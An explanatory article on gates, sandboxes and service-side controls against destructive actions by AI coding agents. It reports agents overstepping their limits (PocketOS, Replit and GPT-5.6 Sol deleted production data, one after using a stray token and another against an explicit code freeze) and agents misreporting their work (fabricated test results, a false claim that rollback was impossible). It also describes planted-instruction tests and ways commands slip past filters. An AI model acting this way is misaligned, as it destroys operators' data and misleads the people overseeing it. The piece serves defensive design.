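# Gates on destructive actions by AI agents: confirmation, signed approval and budget-triggered switches to cheaper models

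## Destructive actions by agents and what a gate is

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a database client or a web service, over many steps to complete a task. Companies now let agents run commands on systems that hold customer records, and several agents have deleted live data that nobody asked them to delete. A gate is a check outside the model that an action must pass before it runs. The gate can be a person who answers yes or no, a second model that answers in the person's place, or a cloud service that refuses to delete anything without a valid approval. A budget cap is a related control that switches an agent to a cheaper model once its spending reaches a set amount, so a different model proposes the next action.

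### From text to action

A language model only produces text, and software called a harness turns that text into actions. The harness sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives the details, such as which shell command to run or what message to send to a web address. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation, which the model uses to produce its next call. This can go on for hundreds of rounds with nobody watching. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that an agent can also search files and use login keys. An agent's bad guess can therefore change files or other systems, while a chatbot's only produces a wrong sentence.

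An agent needs a credential, such as a key or token, to change anything at an outside service. The service checks that the credential is valid and covers the request, then carries out the request regardless of who wrote it or why. An engineer, a nightly script and an agent with the same token get the same result. Agents also tend to run on machines where people have left tokens in files, and an agent can use any token it can read, even if the owner created the token for another purpose.

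A destructive action deletes, overwrites or disables something and is hard to undo. Deleting a source file does little harm if version control, which stores a project's earlier states, still has a copy. Deleting the table that holds a company's bookings is more serious, especially if it contains production data, the live data that a business and its customers depend on, rather than a test copy. The same command can be harmless in one place and ruinous in another, so its wording is often not enough to tell whether it is destructive.

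Written instructions to the agent ("ask before you delete") do not count as a gate, because the same model that proposes the action must also apply them. Such instructions were in place during both of the best-known incidents.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. He was using Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, and had set it to run Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Crane stresses the choice of model because he expected vendors to say he should have used a better one.

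The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Instead of reporting the problem, it set out to delete a volume, the cloud disk on which a database lives, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. It needed a Railway token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete disks. The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service commands, with the token, the command volumeDelete and a volume's identifier. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume's backups were stored in the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy that Crane could still reach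 was three months old.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that this should not be possible. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored the old copy, and Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were missing from PocketOS's database, but the payment processor kept billing them. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told Crane whether it could recover the data.

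*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April post announcing the recovery and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Cooper told ABC News that his team needed thirty minutes to restore the data once he and Crane were in contact, and Crane gave the same figure (Mason Leib, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, 2026).

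Railway published its own account on 28 April. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the customer's machine and called volumeDelete on a production volume, and that the deletion ran at once with no way to undo it. He explains that the API had always run authenticated callers' commands immediately, which the automated scripts that build and release software rely on. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, and Railway has since given the API the same delay.

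Crane wrote that the only recent backups had been in the volume. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the interface. The recovery supports Railway's account. Still, nobody could confirm the backup for thirty hours, so it did little for the people at the rental counters.

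They also disagree about how much a Railway token permits. Crane says every token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

Those involved disagree about who was at fault. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully empowered token had called an old part of the API that lacked the delay. Crane blames both of his vendors, Cursor and Railway. He cites Cursor's advertised guardrails for destructive commands, and a December 2025 incident in which a user told the agent not to run anything and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. He also points out that Railway had promoted a connector for AI agents the day before the deletion, and says it was built on the same permissions. Abdelwahab replies that the connector offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens,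 and that the agent bypassed it.

Cooper's phrase explains less than it seems to. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer used the same command while trying to fix two conflicting volumes and picked the one with the production data. The customer describes this as their own slip in *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a plea for help on Railway's support forum. An API that deletes live data on one unconfirmed request is dangerous for anyone with a token to use. An agent adds to the danger because it acts fast and is ready to try things the operator never had in mind.

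Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so the steps before the deletion (the staging task, the mismatch and the unrelated file) come only from Crane's account. Railway independently confirms the locally stored token and the call.

### Replit, July 2025

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's agent. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, and Replit is a platform where users build applications by describing them. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the live system. The agent's directives file included the rule "No more changes without explicit permission", according to Analytics India Magazine.

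The agent ran a migration anyway. A migration changes a database's structure to match the program's code, and a destructive one deletes whatever no longer fits, including the data inside. UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build* gives the command as "npm run db:push" and explains that the same credential gave access to both the development and production databases. The migration wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data.

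When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly replied that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. LatestLY reproduces the post in which Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked, and according to Replit's own documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback includes database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from production ones automatically, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

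Both actions were destructive even though the data was recovered, because the definition depends on how hard an action is for people to undo. PocketOS's recovery required its host's chief executive to intervene, after more than a day of emergency work by hand. Lemkin's was technically easy, but he first had to disbelieve what the agent had told him about his options.

### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

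Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automated reviewer for the company's own coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeager help: the agent works towards the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow. It uses a credential that it came across, say, or deletes something that was in the way.
- An honest mistake: the agent misjudges what the action will touch, and treats a shared resource as a test one.
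- Planted instructions, usually known as prompt injection: an attacker hides commands in a file or web page, and they divert the agent from its task when it reads them.
- A goal of its own: the model is misaligned, and pursues something that neither the user nor an attacker asked for.

Anthropic wrote that it did not see a model pursuing a goal of its own in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for this. That statement dates from June 2026 at the latest.

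Anthropic tuned its reviewer to catch overeager help and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel lines of work in a code archive, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name. In a third incident, an agent met a login error partway through its task and began to search configuration files for other tokens, which is almost exactly how the PocketOS incident began.

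PocketOS is a clear case of overeager help, because nobody had asked for a deletion and the token came from a file outside the task. It was probably an honest mistake too, since the agent later wrote that it had assumed the volume belonged to staging. Abdelwahab finds this typical, because agents often don't know, as a person would, that production and staging mean different things even where an API treats them alike. Neither he nor Crane mentions planted instructions, and no separate goal is needed to explain the agent's actions.

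The same two reasons explain the Replit deletion, though the case differs in degree. The agent's text mentioned an empty database and an assumption that the migration would be safe, which would make the deletion a mistake about consequences. But Lemkin had forbidden any change at all, while Crane had given general rules about destructive commands. Acting against an express ban goes well beyond the usual overeager case, in which the user never stated the limit.

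### What an agent's confession is worth

That sorting relies partly on what the agents wrote afterwards, which is weak evidence. When Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. Crane presents this as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing". Lemkin's agent wrote that it had panicked, and the press repeated that as an admission.

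The model generates this text as it does any other. The harness sends it the conversation so far, ending with the new question, and the model writes a plausible continuation. It has no log of why it made the earlier call, apart from whatever text it wrote at the time, and a question that implies fault tends to get a contrite answer. Some of the answer will be accurate, because the model can draw on the transcript of its actions. Readers can confirm from that transcript that Crane's agent ran a deletion nobody had requested, but not that it "guessed" the volume belonged to staging. The word "panicked" describes a human state, which logs don't record.

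In Lemkin's case, the agent's statement about the rollback was wrong on a plain matter of fact, yet it sounded no less sure than the agent's other statements. UT Austin tells students that an agent's own report is not evidence and that the operator should check the actual state of the system. Anthropic applies a similar rule before an action runs by removing the agent's prose from what its automated reviewer reads, so that the agent cannot argue the reviewer into a bad decision.

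### What a gate has to settle

A gate can work without information about the agent's motive. Anthropic's defence is to block the action, whichever of the four reasons is behind it. At PocketOS, checking which volume the request named and whether anyone had asked to delete it would have been enough.

A gate has to look up the target of an action independently, because the agent's description may be wrong. An agent that mistakes a production volume for a staging one will ask for permission to delete "the staging volume", and a person who relies on that wording will approve. If the cause is a planted instruction or a goal of the model's own, the wording may be designed to get the action through.

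With confirmation, a person or an automated reviewer decides whether a proposed action should run, one action at a time. In Crane's case, a prompt containing the words "production volume" would have appeared before the request went out.

If a user confirms an action in the agent's own window, a service like Railway still receives only a token, so it can't tell whether someone with authority approved the action. A signed approval gives the service a record it can check, showing who approved which action and when the approval expires.

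A budget cap determines which model the agent may use. This affects the other two questions, because switching to a cheaper model, or downshifting, changes which model proposes the actions and sometimes which model reviews them. Crane's agent was running on the most expensive tier when it deleted his database, so a generous budget does not remove the need for a gate.

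## Where a gate must sit to hold

A rule against deleting production data can be placed in five places: the text the model reads, the model's training, the harness, a proxy that forwards the agent's requests, and the service itself. Rules closer to the user can take into account what the user wants, but an agent has many ways around them. A rule inside the service applies to every caller, but it can use only the request and the credential. PocketOS relied on rules in the text its model read, while its host ran any request with a valid token.

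### Rules in the prompt

A rules file is a page of instructions, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a team keeps at the top level of its code repository for agents to read. It is the cheapest place to put a rule. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), a three-step task cost about 3 cents more than the usual 78 cents when Claude Code was given a 278-word file. A rules file can also hold instructions that no permission system can express, such as leaving the billing code alone until Monday.

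But each agent interprets the file in its own way. Dhuri's file had one rule to implement exactly what each task specified and another to require an idempotency key wherever a request might be retried. An idempotency key is a code from the caller that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice. The two rules unintentionally conflicted on some tasks. Three agents followed the task. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, added the key where the task had not specified it, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0 percent to 67.7 percent. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported the task complete when fewer than half of those tests passed. Dhuri concedes that Codex CLI's reading was defensible and that the hidden tests were based on a different one.

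Instruction files also need upkeep, because agents may follow them after they go out of date. Dhuri cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex CLI followed a stale instruction file in about 90 percent of their choices. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the current code from 4.2 percent to 91.4 percent. Text can steer an agent, but nothing in the file checks whether the agent complied. Dhuri also cites ContextCov, a project that turns the rules in such a file into checks that run outside the model. It reached 88.3 percent compliance, compared with 67.0 percent when the same rules were only in the prompt.

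### Four boundaries, with and without a gate

Dhuri also wanted to know what a rules file does at a security boundary. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode, the last running a DeepSeek model, worked on small repositories inside a container that could reach only the model vendor's API and a mock service. A fourth agent, Gemini CLI, ran out of prepaid credit before this part. Dhuri switched off the agents' permission prompts to measure the file on its own, and put one temptation in each repository:

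- The service refuses a request, and the documentation lists an older route that would work but carries a "do not use" note.
- The agent's token has expired or belongs to the wrong environment. A file that the task does not need contains a more powerful token, and the documentation describes an administrative route that destroys data.
- A document, a code comment or a server's reply contains a planted instruction to send the agent's token to another address.
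- A file recommends an invented software package for a job that needs none.

Each agent faced each temptation in five repositories under three conditions: no file, the rules file with an extra rule about that boundary, and a neutral file. This gave 15 runs per condition at each boundary. For the first three temptations, Dhuri built a gate between the agent and the mock service. Without using a model, the gate compared every request with a fixed list, returned an error for a forbidden one and logged the attempt.

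The plan was to run the no-file and rules-file conditions twice, once with the gate and once without. An error in the run script left the gate on both times, so only the neutral-file condition ran without it. The table shows the number of runs, out of 15 in each cell, in which an agent sent a forbidden request.

| Boundary | No file, gate on | Rules file, gate on | Neutral file, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
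| Refused request | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Destructive route | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Planted instruction | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total, out of 45 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

OpenCode made all five gated attempts, and the gate blocked all 11 requests in them. Without the gate, the mock service rejected the requests in three of the seven runs, and no agent managed to destroy data. The package test had no gate in any condition, and one run with the neutral file added the package.

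Dhuri declines to draw a verdict from this because the registered plan required at least 20 runs per condition and there is no comparison that tests the file without a gate. The last column can't replace that comparison. A blocked agent receives an error that names the gate and may then stop or keep trying, and in some gated runs the gate removed the planted instruction before the agent could read it. The gate's perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Dhuri built the boundaries and then listed them.

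OpenCode's behavior at the destructive boundary is more informative because the situation resembles PocketOS. It used the stray token in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. With the rules file, which banned credentials from outside the task, the token never reached the service. But in one of those five runs, the agent sent seven requests to the destructive route, one of them with an administrator's token from a backup file. Its final message then cited the rule that such a call needs a second operator's confirmation. Five runs are too few to prove much, but the written rule seems to have changed the agent's habit without reliably stopping it, and in that run the gate had to block the requests.

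### What training achieves

Training builds the rule into the model's behavior, so a team has no file to maintain. The vendor pays for the training, and the team has to accept however the next model behaves.

OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits, so it began training its models to avoid data loss. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes the method. During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks, a second model played the user and made conflicting edits. The agent earned a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI also added prompts to Codex CLI so that the agent would ask about a conflict before continuing.

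OpenAI measures the effect by putting user changes and data in the way of a coding task and scoring how well the model avoids overwriting them. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, traces the score from 66 percent to 76 to 88, and notes that this still leaves 12 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows no further gain in the next family. GPT-5.5 scores 0.88, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship released in July 2026, scores 0.83, and the cheaper GPT-5.6 models score lower still. When the model must also complete the task correctly, both GPT-5.5 and Sol drop to 0.44.

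Sol's score may be lower partly because OpenAI gave earlier models extra cautious instructions in their prompts and trained GPT-5.6 to do without them. The test is also deliberately hard, so a score of 0.83 does not mean that Sol will overwrite data in 17% of ordinary tasks.

The same card reports a second test that is closer to ordinary work. OpenAI replayed parts of its own staff's coding sessions with GPT-5.5 and with Sol, and a monitoring model graded what each did next. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. In one case during internal use at OpenAI, a user had authorised Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7, killed their active processes and removed working copies of code. It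 later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 may have been lost. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is partly responsible, and has seen the problem grow when the system prompt stresses persistence.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did far better than Sol on OpenAI's own tests. According to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra caused misaligned outcomes in 2.4 percent of computer-use tasks chosen to provoke them, compared with 22.0 percent for Sol. Another test gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48.2 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

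Half of Sol's rate still means some failures, and even a model that never fails in testing may fail in use. If a model fails in none of $n$ independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 percent confidence. After a thousand clean trials, a company whose agents make 10,000 comparable decisions a month could therefore see up to about 30 failures a month. On 9 September OpenAI added a similar caution to the card, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

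### The harness and its sandbox

The harness is the first place where software can block an action regardless of the model's output. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment. According to OpenAI, the default settings disable network access and allow edits only in the current project. These settings stop an agent from changing the user's other folders or contacting a cloud host. They do not protect files inside the project, where a command such as `git clean -xfd` erases everything that version control does not track.

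Users also open the sandbox themselves, because work often needs the network, for example to install a missing package. Codex lets a user approve full access when a command won't run inside the sandbox. Dhuri turned off each agent's prompts with a start-up flag, which for Codex CLI also removed the sandbox.

In 2026 users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. OpenAI said that in most cases the model had full access, with no sandbox or review. If that is right, those users were relying on Sol's training alone, and the internal case of the three virtual machines suggests that training alone can fail. The explanation doesn't excuse the model, since a sandbox only limits the damage from a bad decision, but it does show that a check is weak if the user can remove it. People are most likely to grant full access when an agent keeps running into limits, which is a poor time to remove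 them. Companies can set the configuration centrally, which Codex supports, but they will then get more requests for exceptions.

The Astra figures give some idea of how much a working harness check helps. In OpenAI's computer-use test, turning on Codex's automated reviewer cut Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes from 22.0 percent to 4.3 percent. That brought Sol most of the way to Astra's unreviewed rate of 2.4 percent, which the reviewer lowered only to 1.8 percent. The check therefore made the most difference for Sol, the less careful model. Sol also rarely tried to get around controls, scoring 0.29 percent on a separate test of such attempts, compared with zero for Astra.

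A harness has little information about the resource a request acts on. It can match the text of a command, but a volume's identifier does not show whether the volume holds production data. An agent can also write a short script that sends the request, in which case a filter for dangerous commands will find only the command to run the script.

### A checker that no text can persuade

A proxy can take the decision away from both the model and the machine it runs on. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe a design of this kind, which they call a Command Gate. It works in three steps:

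1. Propose: the model picks an action from a finite list, $A$, and fills in the parameters. It never writes a raw request to a protected service.
2. Decide: an ordinary program, with no language model in it, computes $\sigma(a, p, c)$. Here $a$ is the action, $p$ its parameters and $c$ the context, such as the user's identity and the scope of the session. The result is either allow or deny.
3. Execute: if the result is allow, a trusted adapter turns the action into a real request.

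Their theorem holds if $\sigma$ is deterministic, it contains no language model, and every action passes through it. Then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is missing from $A$ or that $\sigma$ denies, because only the adapter can send requests, and it sends one only when $\sigma$ allows the action. The agent's reasons for an action are not an input to $\sigma$, so they cannot change the decision.

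Bhattarai and Vu contrast this with any filter that learns to separate commands from data by reading them. They argue that such a filter, including a language model acting as a reviewer, can lower the rate of successful attacks but cannot guarantee that every attack fails, because an attacker can write text that imitates a command. Their argument includes no estimate of how often a filter fails. For mistakes made without an attacker involved, that frequency matters more than whether the filter can fail at all.

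The theorem depends most on the condition that every action passes through the gate, which security engineers call complete mediation. If Crane had put a flawless Command Gate in front of Railway, with no action on its list for deleting volumes, his agent would still have had a shell and a valid token from a file. It could have sent its request straight to Railway, and $\sigma$ would never have run. The agent did something close to this when it bypassed Railway's connector.

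To close the other paths, the operator gives the service's real token to the proxy and never to the agent, and sets up the network so the agent's machine cannot contact the service directly. Someone also has to search for stray tokens, which is the hardest part to finish. Dhuri built a container to isolate the agents, but the harness left API keys for four vendors in every agent's environment. One run printed all four keys, but no run used another vendor's key.

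The list of actions also needs maintenance. Dhuri's gate stopped only the requests on its list, so it would have let through any dangerous route missing from the list. A Command Gate refuses anything not on its list, which is safer, but someone must add each new harmless action before it can run. A gate must also check requests in enough detail to distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones. Dhuri's gate identified requests by their method and path. Railway's API uses GraphQL, which sends all commands to one address and names the command in the body, so a gate that ignores the body could not distinguish volumeDelete from a request to list volumes.

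Bhattarai and Vu's guarantee covers only authorisation. The gate blocks what the policy forbids, but an allowed action can still do harm. If $\sigma$ permits the deletion of staging volumes and accepts the agent's own label for each volume, the gate will approve the PocketOS mistake. An agent with permission to update a table can empty it by writing blanks into every row. Coding agents are harder to gate because they need a shell. "Run this script" is one action with unlimited possible effects, and no fixed program can predict what every script will do. A Command Gate therefore suits a narrow interface to a database or cloud host much better than it suits a developer's command line.

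### Gates inside the service

Every request has to reach the service, whichever token or script it comes from. A gate in the service also covers people, like the Railway customer who picked the wrong volume by hand.

The simplest such gate is deletion protection, a setting that makes the service refuse to delete a particular resource. Amazon's database service, RDS, has one, and requests to delete a protected database fail until someone turns the setting off. It is free and would stop an agent acting on a single wrong guess. A persistent agent may get past it in two calls if its credential allows it both to change the setting and to delete the database, so operators need to split those permissions between credentials. The setting also protects the database but not its contents, so an agent with a connection to the database could still run a destructive migration like the one at Replit.

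A second authentication factor is harder to get around. With MFA delete enabled, Amazon's S3 storage service requires a code from a separate device before it permanently erases a stored version of a file. An agent that finds a token in a file doesn't have that device, and neither does a nightly clean-up script, so the method works best for data that no script needs to erase.

With delayed deletion, the service takes the resource out of use at once but erases it later. Railway, for example, added a 48-hour delay to its API after the PocketOS deletion. Existing scripts keep working because the request still succeeds immediately and needs no confirmation. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample. The delay has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a rarely used volume on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends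 on Sunday evening, before most offices open. An operator should also check whether the agent's credential can shorten the delay, since an agent trying to free up space may do so.

Backups under another credential protect against losses that a delay on deleting whole volumes does not prevent, such as overwritten rows. The agent cannot delete the copies if they are in a separate account, unlike the ones PocketOS knew about, and that account's credential is never on the agent's machine. In the strictest mode of S3's Object Lock, even the account's owner cannot erase a locked version before its retention period ends. A restore only brings back the state at the last copy, so a company with daily backups can lose a day of bookings. The company also has to practise restoring, because an untested backup may turn out to be incomplete when it is needed.

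### Storage bills and the duty to erase

Recoverable deletion means paying to store data after its owner has asked to delete it. This costs little for a single database. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a 500-gigabyte volume after deletion costs about $3.30 for 48 hours or $50 for 30 days.

Delaying permanent deletion costs more when automated tests create and delete many databases. Suppose a team's scripts create and delete 200 test databases a day, each of 20 gigabytes. With a 48-hour delay, the service holds 8,000 gigabytes of deleted data at any time, at $800 a month. With a 30-day delay, it holds 120,000 gigabytes, at $12,000 a month. A long delay for production databases and a short one for test copies avoids most of this cost, but the service then needs a label to tell them apart. That label should come from the operator's own records, not from the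 agent.

The law can also limit how long deleted data may stay recoverable. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay. The organisation normally has one month to tell them what it has done. A 48-hour delay fits easily within that month, but a backup that nobody can erase for a year is much harder to reconcile with the regulation. Some organisations keep a list of the records they have erased and repeat the erasures whenever they restore an old backup, although the data stays in the backup until the backup expires.

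Another method is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the customer asks for erasure. Every copy then becomes unreadable, including the locked ones. Key deletion then most needs a gate, because an agent that deletes the wrong key destroys the live data and all its backups in one step. Amazon's key management service imposes a wait of 7 to 30 days before it deletes a key, which uses up part of the month.

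## Deciding which actions need a gate

Most of an agent's work needs no check, such as reading files, running tests and editing code that version control can restore. Holding up all of this work would soon take more time than the agent saves. A gate therefore allows each proposed action, refuses it, or holds it until a person or an automated reviewer approves or rejects it.

### What the gate needs to know

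The most useful fact about an action is whether anyone can undo it. In *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026) draws on his work on Anthropic's internal testing systems to propose an "undo test", which checks whether the agent can restore the previous state by itself and how much damage a mistake would do. If the agent can roll back and the damage is tolerable, a log entry is enough. Otherwise someone else has to approve the action. The PocketOS deletion fails both parts of the test, since the recovery needed the host's chief executive.

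Malhotra also considers whether anyone would notice a mistake. If an agent wrongly switches a software test back on, the build fails and a person can switch the test off again. If it wrongly skips a test, every check still passes while a bug moves towards production. His team therefore lets the agent switch tests back on but leaves skipping them to people. The same applies to deletions. Customers would soon report a missing bookings table, but the loss of an archive that accountants open once a year may go unnoticed.

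The gate needs four more facts:

- Amount: deleting one row and emptying a table can take nearly identical commands.
- Ownership: an agent can usually clean up what it created in the same run, and the gate can keep a list of those things. A check against the user's request would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from deleting machines 5, 6 and 7 when the user had named 1, 2 and 3.
- Production or not: the gate looks this up in the operator's records and treats anything unlabelled as production.
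- Reach: nobody can recall an email, a payment or a public post, and a backup is no use against one.

In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) reduce the decision to reversibility and impact. They warn that a coarse classification blocks safe actions, while a very fine one becomes a burden to maintain.

### Refuse first, then allow, then ask

Huang and Zhou also describe the order in which a gate usually checks its rules. It checks the refuse rules first, and a match blocks the action even if another rule allows it. It then checks the allow rules, and a match lets the action run. An action that matches neither goes to a person.

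Suppose a company allows every change in staging but bans deleting any backup. If an agent tries to delete staging's backup, both rules apply, and the gate blocks the deletion because it checks bans first. Someone can therefore add a broad allow rule later without accidentally lifting a ban.

The default for actions that no rule covers matters more than any single rule, because nobody can list everything an agent might try. Allowing these actions by default leaves the same gap as Dhuri's fixed list. Asking by default interrupts people more often, and nobody is there to answer during an overnight run. Harnesses handle unattended runs differently. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source agent applications and toolkits. Codex CLI refused a deletion when it ran without a user, because no one could approve it. Crush, another coding agent, approves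 calls automatically in unattended runs, which removes the check when it is most needed.

### GitLab's rules

GitLab, a platform where companies store and build their code, has a rule system of this kind in beta. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* divides tools into read, write and delete, and an administrator can give each tool one of three modes. Always Allow runs the tool without asking. Always Ask pauses the agent and shows the user a card with the tool's name, a description of the action and buttons to approve or reject it. Always Deny hides the tool from the agent. By default, read tools are set to Always Allow, and write and delete tools are set to Always Ask.

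The owner of a group of projects sets rules for all of them. A project can set its own rule for the same tool, but only if it is at least as strict as the group's. For example, if the group sets a deletion tool to Always Ask, a project can keep that setting or choose Always Deny, but it can't choose Always Allow. Group rules override the defaults and can be looser than them.

If the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent receives no tools. But a tool with no rule at any level defaults to Always Allow. The three categories have their own defaults, so this presumably affects only tools outside them, such as a new one that nobody has classified. Asking for approval would be safer for those tools. Within a single project, GitLab's rules depend on the tool and the user's role rather than on the target, so a deletion tool gets the same mode whether it targets a scratch copy or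 the project's main code.

### Hints from the tool's author

GitLab can classify its own tools, but many agents use tools written by strangers. Agents usually connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which a server offers tools and a host (the application that runs the agent) calls them. A tool's author can attach four yes-or-no hints to it. A March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains the hints and gives the default a host should assume for any hint the author omits.

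| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | false |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems | true |

A tool with no hints thus counts as destructive. Tool developers use the hints unevenly. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected the hints on 98,291 tools from live servers. The destructive hint was present on 65.8 percent, but most of those tools were also marked read-only, which makes the destructive hint meaningless. Only 3.1 percent of all the tools declared a destructive operation. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found hints or other annotations on 325 of the 1,856 tools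 in a smaller collection.

Yao and colleagues found that a hint marking a tool as destructive made no difference in 39 of the 41 hosts they studied. Seven of those 39 ask before ordinary calls regardless of the hint, and the other 32 have no approval step in their default setup. Only Codex CLI uses the hints to decide whether to ask.

The same study estimates what would happen if every host asked for approval unless a tool was marked read-only or non-destructive. The researchers paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications and weighted the pairs to represent the wider registry. The change would cut the share of pairs with no enforced approval from 60.7 to 5.4 percent. The remaining 5.4 percent involve destructive tools whose authors marked them as safe. The change would also add many needless prompts. Among tools that looked destructive but were not, the share of pairs with a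 prompt would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent.

A gate can't rely on hints because of those wrong labels. A server can declare a tool read-only and still use it to delete files, as the maintainers of Model Context Protocol acknowledge. *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, part of the protocol's official developer documentation, tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. An honest author can also change the code and forget to update the hint. And because a hint applies to a whole tool, one that runs any database query has the same hint whether it counts rows or deletes the database. The maintainers list a draft proposal for checks before a call, and have not yet decided whether hints should be able to change between calls.

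Hints are still useful because wrongly treating a tool as read-only lets a deletion through, which is worse than the one unnecessary question that results from wrongly treating it as destructive. A sensible operator therefore lets any tool author's hint make the gate stricter, but relaxes it only for tools the operator has examined. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends such vetting before an agent gets access to a tool, for example by comparing the description with the code.

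### The effect, not the text

Even if the operator has classified every tool correctly, the gate must still determine what each call will do, and the text of a shell command is a poor guide. `python cleanup.py` doesn't name a target. A gate that allows anything starting with `git status` will also allow `git status && rm -rf data`, unless it checks each command in the chain separately. `cd build; rm -rf *` empties the build folder if it exists, and otherwise empties whatever folder the agent is in.

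In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, that post is the only source and has since disappeared.

The developer had asked for eleven repairs to software that analyses stock-option data, and told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly, as TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts. The eleventh required the agent to rebuild an old test copy, which contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that points to another folder, and these pointed to the live files.

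According to Volný's Czech report *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent wrote a Python script to remove the old copy. The script was written not to follow symbolic links, but junctions are a different kind of pointer, so it followed them and deleted the files it found. It removed 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the test copy. It also destroyed the local Git repository's history, so version control could not restore the files.

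A reviewer who read that script would probably have approved it, because the user wanted the test copy rebuilt and the script targeted the test copy and contained a safeguard. The danger was in the file system, and a gate could have found it by working out the real location of every path and blocking those outside the test folder. More simply, the operator could run such scripts under an account that cannot write to the live folder, so that Windows would block the deletions.

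### Dry runs and row counts

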